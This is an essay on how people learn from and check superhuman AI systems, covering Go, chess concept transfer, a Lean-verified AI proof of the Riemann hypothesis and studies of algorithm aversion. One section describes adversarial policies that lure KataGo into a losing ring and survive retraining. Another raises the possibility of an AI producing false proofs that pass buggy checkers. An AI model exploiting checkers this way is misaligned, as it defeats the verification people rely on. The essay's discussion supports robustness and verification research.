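Shin Jin-seo had not expected KataGo's first move, move 3 of game 1, at all. He told reporters that it had undone all his preparation after only two moves, and that he had even wanted to ask for a restart. As Morse understood his comments, he took the strange move as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him instead of the best ones. He therefore played too defensively, then too aggressively to make up for it. *The Night Shin Jin-seo Beat KataGo* (technews, 2026) summarizes a report in which he gave a different reason. He had imitated the AI's style early on, which led to the kind of fierce fighting he could not win.

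Morse had at first drawn the same conclusion about the move, because KataGo's handicap setting makes it play awkward moves that a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly. But the setting was apparently off. He thought the move astoundingly unlikely without it and could not explain why KataGo had played it.

Shin Jin-seo won the second game by 4½ points. According to the newspaper's report on this game, *South Korea's Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo* (2026), he chose the "flying knife", a long standard sequence that fills a large part of the board and leaves less room for his opponent to catch up. This opening is so complicated that professionals still make mistakes in it after years of study. KataGo's calculations do not account for an opponent who has memorized the correct moves, and Shin Jin-seo had learned them from KataGo itself. He won the third game by 11½ points, giving up small amounts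 of territory to keep the position simple.

The same report explains why people find engines so hard to fight. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponent is almost certain that it has an answer ready. The safest course is usually to avoid the fight, even though the engine may have miscalculated. Kasparov gave Deep Blue the same benefit of the doubt. In game 2, Shin Jin-seo thought for a while that he was losing such a fight, but calmed himself and found the right move.

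Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo was better than KataGo in this match at reading, which means calculating sequences of moves, but that KataGo was much better at judging the positions at the end of those sequences. A player may correctly read two lines, each leading to a win by seven to nine points, and not know which is better. If Morse is right, this helps explain why professionals struggle to learn the reasons for KataGo's moves. They can check its sequences themselves, but its judgment of the final position comes from a network that nobody can fully explain.

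### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract some of this judgment from a chess program and teach it to people. They later published the work in the journal PNAS as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Its network turns each position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a position can have more or less of it. They searched for useful concepts as follows:

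1. They compared positions along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions along worse lines that it had considered.
2. They looked for a direction v in which the preferred positions consistently scored higher. In symbols, v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the lists of numbers for a preferred and a worse position. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave out irrelevant information.
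3. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games.
4. They tried teaching each concept to another AI system that lacked it, using example positions, and kept those that improved its choices.
5. They turned positions that strongly showed the remaining concepts into puzzles.

Four grandmasters then took part in a test with three phases. In the first, they solved puzzles without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and the main lines it had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them in words what a concept was. The preprint reports the scores as percentages, and the numbers of puzzles follow from its totals for each player:

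| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Nearly half of this gain came from the first grandmaster, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. Without the first, the combined score rose from 13 out of 40 to 19, which could easily be due to chance.

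The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines in between. The second set may have been easier, or the players may have become used to the format. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a different one. The test did not show whether they remembered the ideas later or used them in their own games.

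The players' comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved its bishop to attack a knight (9.Bg5), provoked Black into chasing the bishop away with a pawn (9...h6), and only then retreated to a normal square. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to that square. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that the pawn move made one of Black's plans less effective and gave White a target to attack. This player found AlphaZero's move in none of the four puzzles for this concept at first, and in two of four afterward.

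The same pawn move makes a queen sacrifice possible in one of the lines AlphaZero calculated. White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then keeps bringing out pieces, because Black's weakened king gives White the better game. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. Players can check an idea like this move by move, even if they would never have looked for it.

Attempts to teach another concept, accepting fewer pieces in return for more space and activity, failed. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first phase but missed some of the ideas behind it, then rejected its move in a later puzzle because of a reply that tried to keep Black's extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players, unlike AlphaZero, are taught general rules, such as bringing the king to safety early, and so overlook moves that break them.

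*AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that some models can now justify their moves in English. But the explanation may not be the reason the model chose the move, just as a grandmaster may explain a move with a winning line found only after the game. The concepts in the chess experiment did come from the network that helped choose AlphaZero's moves, though a grandmaster had to put them into words.

### The blind spot

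All these players learn from engines because the engines almost always play better than they do. Tony Wang and other researchers found an exception when they trained a program only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The program learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the program's groups, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo did not detect the danger in time. The attack could succeed even when KataGo ran 10 million steps of search for each move.

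One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs. The programs' mistake looks absurd to a human player. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the positions in later versions of the attack are also easy for people to handle. Someone who had seen only KataGo's results would have had no reason to expect it to fail at something so simple.

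KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training the program on such positions. The researchers then trained their attacking program further and found a new version of the attack, which won 65% of its games against the KataGo of December 2023. The developer added positions from that attack to the training. A third version still won 56% against the KataGo of May 2024, although KataGo searched 16 times as much per move as in the previous test. These win rates are lower than the original one, so the repairs seem to have made the attack harder, but they did not remove the underlying fault.

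Morse said in 2026 that the most obvious attacks no longer work, and that Shin Jin-seo had not used any in his match. He also believes that many other weaknesses exist, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He thinks they matter little because the developer can train KataGo on each one once someone finds it. The results from 2024 are a reason to doubt this, since training on known examples twice failed to protect KataGo against new versions of the same attack.

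KataGo's excellent record comes from games in which its opponents were trying to play good Go. If a failure has not occurred in 3,000 such games, one can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than one in 1,000 of them. This estimate does not apply to an opponent who is trying to cause the failure and may be able to do so in most games. Professionals preparing for a tournament can largely ignore the problem, because they can recognize a surrounded ring for themselves and their opponents will be human. Anyone relying on KataGo against an opponent who was free to study it for mistakes could not trust its record in the same way.

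## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no one has read

Go players can test an engine's advice by playing games with it. Mathematicians test a claim by checking its proof, which for most of history meant following the argument. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, which no one had read in full. By the next day, others had confirmed that it was correct.

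### What the hypothesis states

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the primes follow this pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, asks readers to imagine that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln(x). If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes up to n never differs from this model's prediction by much more than √n. Below one million, for example, the model predicts about 78,630 primes and there are 78,498. The difference is about 130, while √n is 1,000.

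Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. For numbers s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and it can be extended in a standard way to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. This is equivalent to a limit of about √n on the error in the count of primes, because each of these zeros adds a wave to the count whose height grows like n^β, where β is the zero's real part. A single zero with real part 0.6 would sometimes push the error up to about n^0.6. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a limit of about √n is the best possible.

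Six weeks before Alpöge's release, on 6 October, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematics papers produced by AI. One result showed that no nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part more than 3/8 away from ½. This means the standard estimate of the number of primes up to n can be off by roughly n^(7/8). Up to a trillion, where there are about 38 billion primes, the result allows an error of 32 billion, while the full hypothesis allows only about a million. The weaker limit becomes more useful as n grows, and Aaronson thought it already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory.

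Alpöge's proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a family of related functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes of a particular form, such as those ending in 7.

### The release

Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, which *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes at length. As a student, Alpöge had secretly planned to work on the problem decades later and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He wrote that he had steered Claude toward combining two ideas that had already worked together in a simpler setting. After that, "Claude began to leave me in awe" and "far outpaced" him. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

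Alpöge did not release a paper. He said in a note that the written version was more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to post such unreadable "slop". A few days later he admitted that the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than eight years to read at 20 pages a day. Alpöge said he had padded the proof because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

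### Checking the proof

The code is in Lean, a proof assistant. This is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The part of Lean that does the checking is its kernel, and Mathlib is a large library of definitions and theorems that experts have reviewed. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

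1. Does the formal statement match the theorem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile, so that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how easily a formal statement can go wrong. The theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. His two lines of Lean look right, but they refer to the "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Longer statements are much harder to check. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones. OpenAI's October release included about 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38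 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it, which experts had reviewed. Alpöge's claim takes up only two of the 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code. One file states the results, and the other proves them by citing theorems from the other files. Someone who wants to know what the code proves only needs to read those two files and Mathlib's definitions.

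Compiling so much code takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a 96-core machine. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all of Alpöge's files without errors on the day of the release (Sutherland 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Dozens of others had done the same by the next day.

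A program can also prove the wrong theorem under the right name, for instance by changing a definition so that the statement becomes trivially true. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file containing Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and none of Alpöge's code. Two independent programs compared that statement with the one his code proves and found them identical. Sutherland also confirmed that the proof assumes only three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume its conclusion or something equivalent.

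The question about bugs had become urgent in July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted, although it was not valid. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel failed to check certain expressions. He fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a clear report. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof, because the version Kumar used had an unrelated bug.

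Volunteers checked the Riemann proof with the official kernel and several independent checkers, all of which accepted it. Two of the independent checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as set theory is consistent. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced "full confidence" in the proof and reported satisfactory answers to all four questions.

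### What people still take on trust

Someone who accepts these results still relies on the computers that ran the checks, on Mathlib's experts having stated the hypothesis correctly, and on the consistency of set theory, which nearly all of mathematics assumes anyway. Even a checker that has been proved correct can go wrong if the software used to build and run it has a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that this is why con-ron repeats con-leche's method in a different programming language. The same bug is unlikely to exist in both.

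The checks are not fully independent of one another. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its consistency under close human supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude's help. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel in July because part of it was copied from that kernel.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers help much. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He notes that nanoda also accepted the false proof in the Collatz case. De Moura concludes from the same case that independent checkers do help, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and one of them had already been fixed.

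Both have a point. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checkers passes 1% of false proofs. If their failures were unrelated, only one false proof in 10,000 would pass both. An AI that can try many proofs may still find one that does, as the attackers found KataGo's weakness. But an error in the Riemann proof would have had to get past at least five checkers, including two that come with proofs that they are sound. That makes an undetected error very unlikely, and there is no sign that Claude was looking for a false proof that would pass.

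Aaronson was confident on the day of the release for a different reason. He noted that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction so far, while several without them had. This track record is weaker evidence than it seems. About 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not. If Lean made no difference, there would still be about a one in six chance that all three withdrawn papers lacked Lean code (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). All three also had the same kind of error, a wrong sign, so they may not be independent evidence. The better reason to trust the Riemann proof is that programs checked every step of it.

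Most people who believe the theorem have not run a checker and rely on those who have. They could run one themselves, since Nanoda took less than half an hour to check the full proof for Sutherland.

### Arguments that people can read

A second claimed proof, which people could read, appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that the Italian mathematician Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year before posting it. According to Torres, Vakil added about eight hours later that several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft.

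The draft's problems have not been fixed. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed, or about one every three pages. Many of these may be slips that Masullo can correct. A more serious problem is that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the draft leaves the original problem unsolved. Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

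By the end of November, people had a correct proof they could not follow, and Masullo's more readable proof had failed. Because they could read it, they were able to locate the step that was wrong, and he or someone else can now try to repair it.

Sometimes a readable argument and a Lean proof are published together, and readers may assume that the Lean proof guarantees that the text is correct. OpenAI released both in September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* described the Lean version as the most important part of the release, since anyone could check it without taking the company's word.

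Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean version that compiles does not show that the written argument is correct. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. They asked for the same argument in Lean, but ChatGPT returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that the Lean version had compiled would have thought the original was sound.

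Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's release. One estimate in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, because it sums a different series. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in the Lean code. They say that Lean has checked the theorem but not the paper's proof of it, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong.

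They also argue that no program can translate mathematical writing faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop. This result covers the worst cases, so we can't infer from it how often such translations go wrong in practice. Their examples are more useful for that, though there are only a few.

### Attempts to make the proof readable

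Torres notes that the Riemann proof avoided this problem at first because it had no written argument to mistranslate. That changed within days. McBurnett lists several attempts to make the proof easier to read by 30 November:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than the original, and added a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page explanation, then published a 45-page outline of the shorter proof.
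- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude, which identifies the steps it still takes on trust.

Lean does not check these explanations. A passage may describe a different argument from the one in the code, and it may be wrong even though the theorem is true. Someone has to compare the explanation with the code, which means doing the reading that everyone could put off once Lean had checked the proof.

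The overall strategy is at least fairly clear. Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes it in three stages. The proof first shows that certain sums over the primes stay below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and that such stretches occur as far out as one likes. A zero with a real part greater than ½ would break this limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry of the zeta function then rules out zeros on the other side. The second and third stages use well-understood methods. Nearly all the difficulty lies in establishing the limit, which takes long chains of constructions from several advanced areas of number theory. Even with the strategy laid out, Buzzard said, in a remark that McBurnett quotes, "we don't even know why the theorem is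 true".

The padding explains some of the difficulty, but AI proofs may also be hard to read because models build arguments differently from people. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook. Three models were asked to prove each proposition in order, using only Euclid's definitions, his basic assumptions and the propositions already proved. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did it once each. Li and colleagues then compared each proof's citations with those in Thomas Heath's standard English translation.

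They measured similarity by dividing the number of citations that two proofs share by the number that appear in either. If one proof cites five results, another cites eight, and four are the same, the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. The average was about 0.68 between two runs of Opus but 0.37 between Opus and the human proofs. About 40% of the AI citations went to definitions and basic assumptions, compared with 13% of the human ones. The models tended to rebuild an argument from the foundations where Euclid cited a later result that already contained it. Their proofs were also longer, averaging 375 to 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 in Heath.

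Some of this difference probably comes from how the proofs cite what they use. Li and colleagues told the models to list every item they used, while Euclid's text often relies on definitions without mentioning them. The Opus proofs took the same route as Euclid's in about 68% of cases, differing only in how finely they cited, and a different route in about 27%. The comparison also has just one human author, so we can't tell from it how much two people would differ. Two runs of the same model are naturally alike, but different models also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled Heath.

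Opus departed from the human proof more often on harder propositions. It took a different route in 10% of the propositions with the shortest human proofs and 69% of those with the longest. If this trend continues beyond Euclid, people will find AI proofs least familiar where they most need help to follow them. But the Riemann hypothesis is very different from ancient geometry, and nobody has tested whether the trend extends that far.

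### Reactions to OpenAI's October release

Mathematicians had faced a similar situation on a larger scale six weeks earlier. Two days after OpenAI posted its 722 papers, the group blog Proofs and Prompts collected short responses in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Because the contributors chose to write in, their responses don't show how common each feeling was, but they do show how differently people reacted to the same event.

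Some felt wonder. Tim Santens had regarded the limit on the zeros of the zeta function as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognized one of his own favorite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems and wrote, "I am stunned." Nicholas Williams grieved the end of an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart, and wrote that "this feels sad for those of us who like to solve problems". Henry Bradford described "disorientation and bewilderment" and worried that talented young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the subject.

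Henry Wilton angrily called the release "a tsunami that we have no time to prepare for" and accused OpenAI of damaging a community whose published work had trained its models. He also complained that OpenAI had not named the authors, submitted the papers to journals or said how often its attempts failed. Without the number of failures, nobody can work out a track record from a list of successes.

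Several of the same people were already planning how to absorb the results. Wilton expected that checking and digesting the papers in his field would take months. Williams wrote that "the end goal must always be human understanding", and Sauer wanted mathematicians to expand their idea of what they do. A week later, in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcomed the idea of translating all of mathematics into Lean but warned that a rushed, poor translation would probably cause lasting damage.

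Almost all of these reactions came before anyone could have checked many of the papers. Xiaolei Wu, who works in group theory, read the list of solved problems on a phone and said it "looked unreal". Wilton said he had not looked at any of the papers in detail. While others were responding mainly to the list, Sauer could partly follow the work that amazed him. He could see what the model had done with his method and how far apart the two problems were.

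The scale of the list was still remarkable. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) had called 6 October "arguably the most earth-shattering event in the entire history of mathematics". After Alpöge's announcement, he thought that description might have to go to 20 November instead.

### Whether a proof has to be understood

The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted the theorem at once and looked forward to others explaining its ideas. Aaronson also expected the proof to stand, but thought mathematicians would be satisfied only once they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, probably years later. Both treat correctness and understanding as separate achievements, either of which can come first.

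In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that proofs have a special status because they give people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a person can go through a proof alone and see that it works, but only if the proof is intelligible and people can share its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede think a formal proof that only a machine can follow loses this advantage, even if it is correct.

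They concede that mathematicians regularly rely on each other for results outside their own field, so most people who use a difficult theorem already believe it on someone else's word. Running a checker oneself is arguably better, because it means trusting software that many people have tested rather than a few experts. But when experts have read a proof, at least a few people know why the theorem is true and can teach others. On 21 November, nobody could yet explain all of Alpöge's proof in this way.

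This argument began with the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer check them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be "surveyable", meaning that a mathematician can read and verify it in full, which nobody could do here. He concluded that accepting the theorem meant changing what counts as a proof, because belief in it rested partly on running a computer, which is something like an experiment.

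Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied the next year that people need to survey a proof only to tell whether it is correct. An argument they cannot survey may still be a proof. This reply is stronger now than it was in 1980, because people have other ways to check a proof. Hales (2026) notes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that mathematicians have since formalized the four-color theorem, among other results. If Teller is right, the Riemann proof is a proof in the ordinary sense.

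The Riemann proof is also more opaque than Appel and Haken's. They understood their strategy, could explain why checking the cases would settle the question, and used a computer only for the part that was too long for people to do. Claude supplied much of the argument for the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians have had to recover the strategy from the code.

In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston gave a different explanation for the unease about the four-color theorem. He suggested that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as to know that it was, and that their unease had little to do with doubts about the proof. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) uses Thurston's more general statement of this point as a motto: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

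David Bessis, a former research mathematician, says the second-best theorem of his career took only a few pages to prove once he had found the right definitions. Finding them was the hard part, and others went on to use the definitions more than the theorem. Alpöge seems to agree. McBurnett quotes him as saying that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If they are right, a proof that needs 17 million lines, or even 300,000, may mean that mathematicians haven't yet found the best definitions.

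The mathematician Terence Tao had foreseen the situation in August. In Tao (2026), *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He divided the solving of a problem into five stages. The Riemann proof has reached them very unevenly:

| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof by 30 November 2026 |
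|---|---|---|
| Generation | Finding a proof | Complete on 20 November |
| Verification | Confirming that it is correct | Complete on 21 November |
| Communication | Explaining it so that others can follow | Several accounts, mostly written with AI |
| Digestion and acceptance | Other mathematicians absorbing the ideas and using them in their own work | Just beginning |
| Canonicalization | Finding the right version of the proof and making it part of standard theory | Not yet begun |

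Tao argues that people used to reach the later stages more or less automatically. Someone who solved a hard problem usually had to develop a new technique, learn to explain it and train students to use it, so solving problems was a good sign of overall progress. AI weakens that connection, which makes this a case of Goodhart's law. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), written on the day of Alpöge's release, ranks that day's three AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them. Tao put the Riemann proof last, though he noted that it had the advantage of a human author whom people could ask about it.

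A solution that arrives too early may slow a field down. In September, Tao (2026) worried on Mastodon that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Bessis describes a case that didn't involve AI. He announced his best theorem in a single remark on a slide, never wrote out the proof, and later realized that claiming the result had removed anyone else's reason to do the work. The rush to explain the Riemann proof suggests that this may not happen to famous problems, but few of the hundreds of results from October will attract so much effort.

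One remedy is to give more credit for explanation. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that a new and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned. Tao also wants to reward people who digest results, but he warns that AI-written explanations can be too smooth. When people write up a proof, they leave traces of what they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful step, that show readers where to slow down.

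In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) doubts that digestion can replace discovery at all. He argues that people understand best what they have written up themselves, and points out that Tao, when he published a digestion of another AI result, disclosed that it reported AI-generated thoughts. A novice can play two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and will win one game or draw both without understanding anything. Weinreich fears that mathematicians will likewise become messengers, passing AI explanations of AI proofs to one another.

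The explanations of the Riemann proof give some support to this fear, since AI models wrote much of the text. But mathematicians have always learned most of what they know from proofs that other people discovered, and many come to understand them well. Weinreich's proposal for journals suggests a way to test this understanding. Mathematicians could claim a share in a result, even after publication, if they showed that they understood it completely by explaining it in full to skeptical experts. Someone could in principle do this for Alpöge's proof, even if an AI model wrote the account they learned it from. Weinreich estimates that explaining a whole paper this way often takes an entire graduate course.

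## Taking advice from a system one cannot inspect

Anyone who doubts the proof of the four color theorem can run a program that checks it. People who receive a forecast, a diagnosis or a chatbot's opinion usually have to act before they can test it. They must decide how far to trust it over their own judgment, often with little idea of how the adviser reached it. Some experiments seem to show that people unreasonably distrust algorithms, while others seem to show that people trust algorithms more than they trust other people.

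### Weight of advice

In many of these experiments, a participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance toward the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 100 coins, hears an adviser say 160 and settles on 130. The weight they gave the advice is (130 − 100) / (160 − 100), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it in full. Philosophers call it preemption when someone adopts advice because they let the adviser's authority replace their own reasons. A weight of 1 alone doesn't establish preemption, since the advice may have made the person notice a mistake in their first guess.

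How much weight a person should give advice depends on their own accuracy and the adviser's. If neither tends to guess too high or too low and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is a² / (a² + b²), where a is the typical size of the person's error and b is the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, which means averaging their estimates. If the person typically misses by 20 and the adviser by 10, it is 400/500, or 0.8.

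Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people typically move only 30% to 35% of the way from their own estimate toward the adviser's. This barely reduces their accuracy when the adviser is no better than they are. If both typically miss by 20, moving 30% of the way leaves an error of about 15.2, compared with 14.1 if they moved the best distance. But if the adviser typically misses by only 10, moving 30% leaves an error of 14.3 instead of 8.9. Giving advice too little weight hurts accuracy mainly when the adviser is much better, which is also when people are least likely to understand the adviser's reasoning.

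### Losing confidence in a model

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. In the first of five experiments, 361 participants played a university admissions officer and predicted from application data how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. One group first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them.

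Dietvorst and his colleagues found the same thing when they asked people to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model missed by about four places on average and the participants by about eight. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the data from the larger of two such experiments, gives the number who chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Chose the model | Share |
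|---|---|---|
| Neither set of forecasts | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Only their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| Only the model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

Overall, seeing the model perform cut the share of people who chose it from 57% to 43%. This is a large effect, but the name "algorithm aversion" overstates it, because many people still chose the model after seeing it make mistakes, and many others rejected it without seeing any.

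Losing some confidence in the model was also reasonable. In the admissions task, people who had not seen any forecasts expected the model to come within five percentiles of the truth 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts put this at 28%. Judging by the bonuses the model would have earned, the true figure was about 18%, so seeing its forecasts had made their beliefs more accurate. The model's average error was about 23 percentiles, and the participants' own was about 27. If the students were evenly spread, guessing the 50th percentile for all of them would give an average error of 25, so the participants would have done better by doing that.

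Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts thought the model would come within five percentiles 37% of the time and that they would do so 32% of the time. Their bonus depended on coming that close, yet most of them chose to base it on their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecaster chose the human. Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes, which might be a reason to give a person another chance. But they got no feedback during the bonus rounds of the admissions task, so they could not learn from any mistakes they made there.

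### Preferring the algorithm

Logg and colleagues gave people identical advice and varied only the label. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that an algorithm had calculated the estimate from earlier participants' guesses, and others read that it was the average of those guesses. Both descriptions were true. The average weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one.

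The difference was similar when people predicted how high songs would place on a chart (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to guess the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

Seventy people who worked in US national security were harder to persuade than ordinary participants. They gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants who had received the algorithm's advice. This comparison rests on only three questions, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyberattack, and the sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline.

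Even people who preferred algorithms gave them too little weight. In a further experiment, participants gave a weight of 0.24 to one other person's guess and 0.34 to an algorithm that they knew was based on 314 people's guesses. By the formula above, a guess from one similar person should get a weight of 0.5, and the average of 314 people's guesses should get nearly 1 if their errors are unrelated. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm more than they underweighted the other person.

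### What reconciles the results

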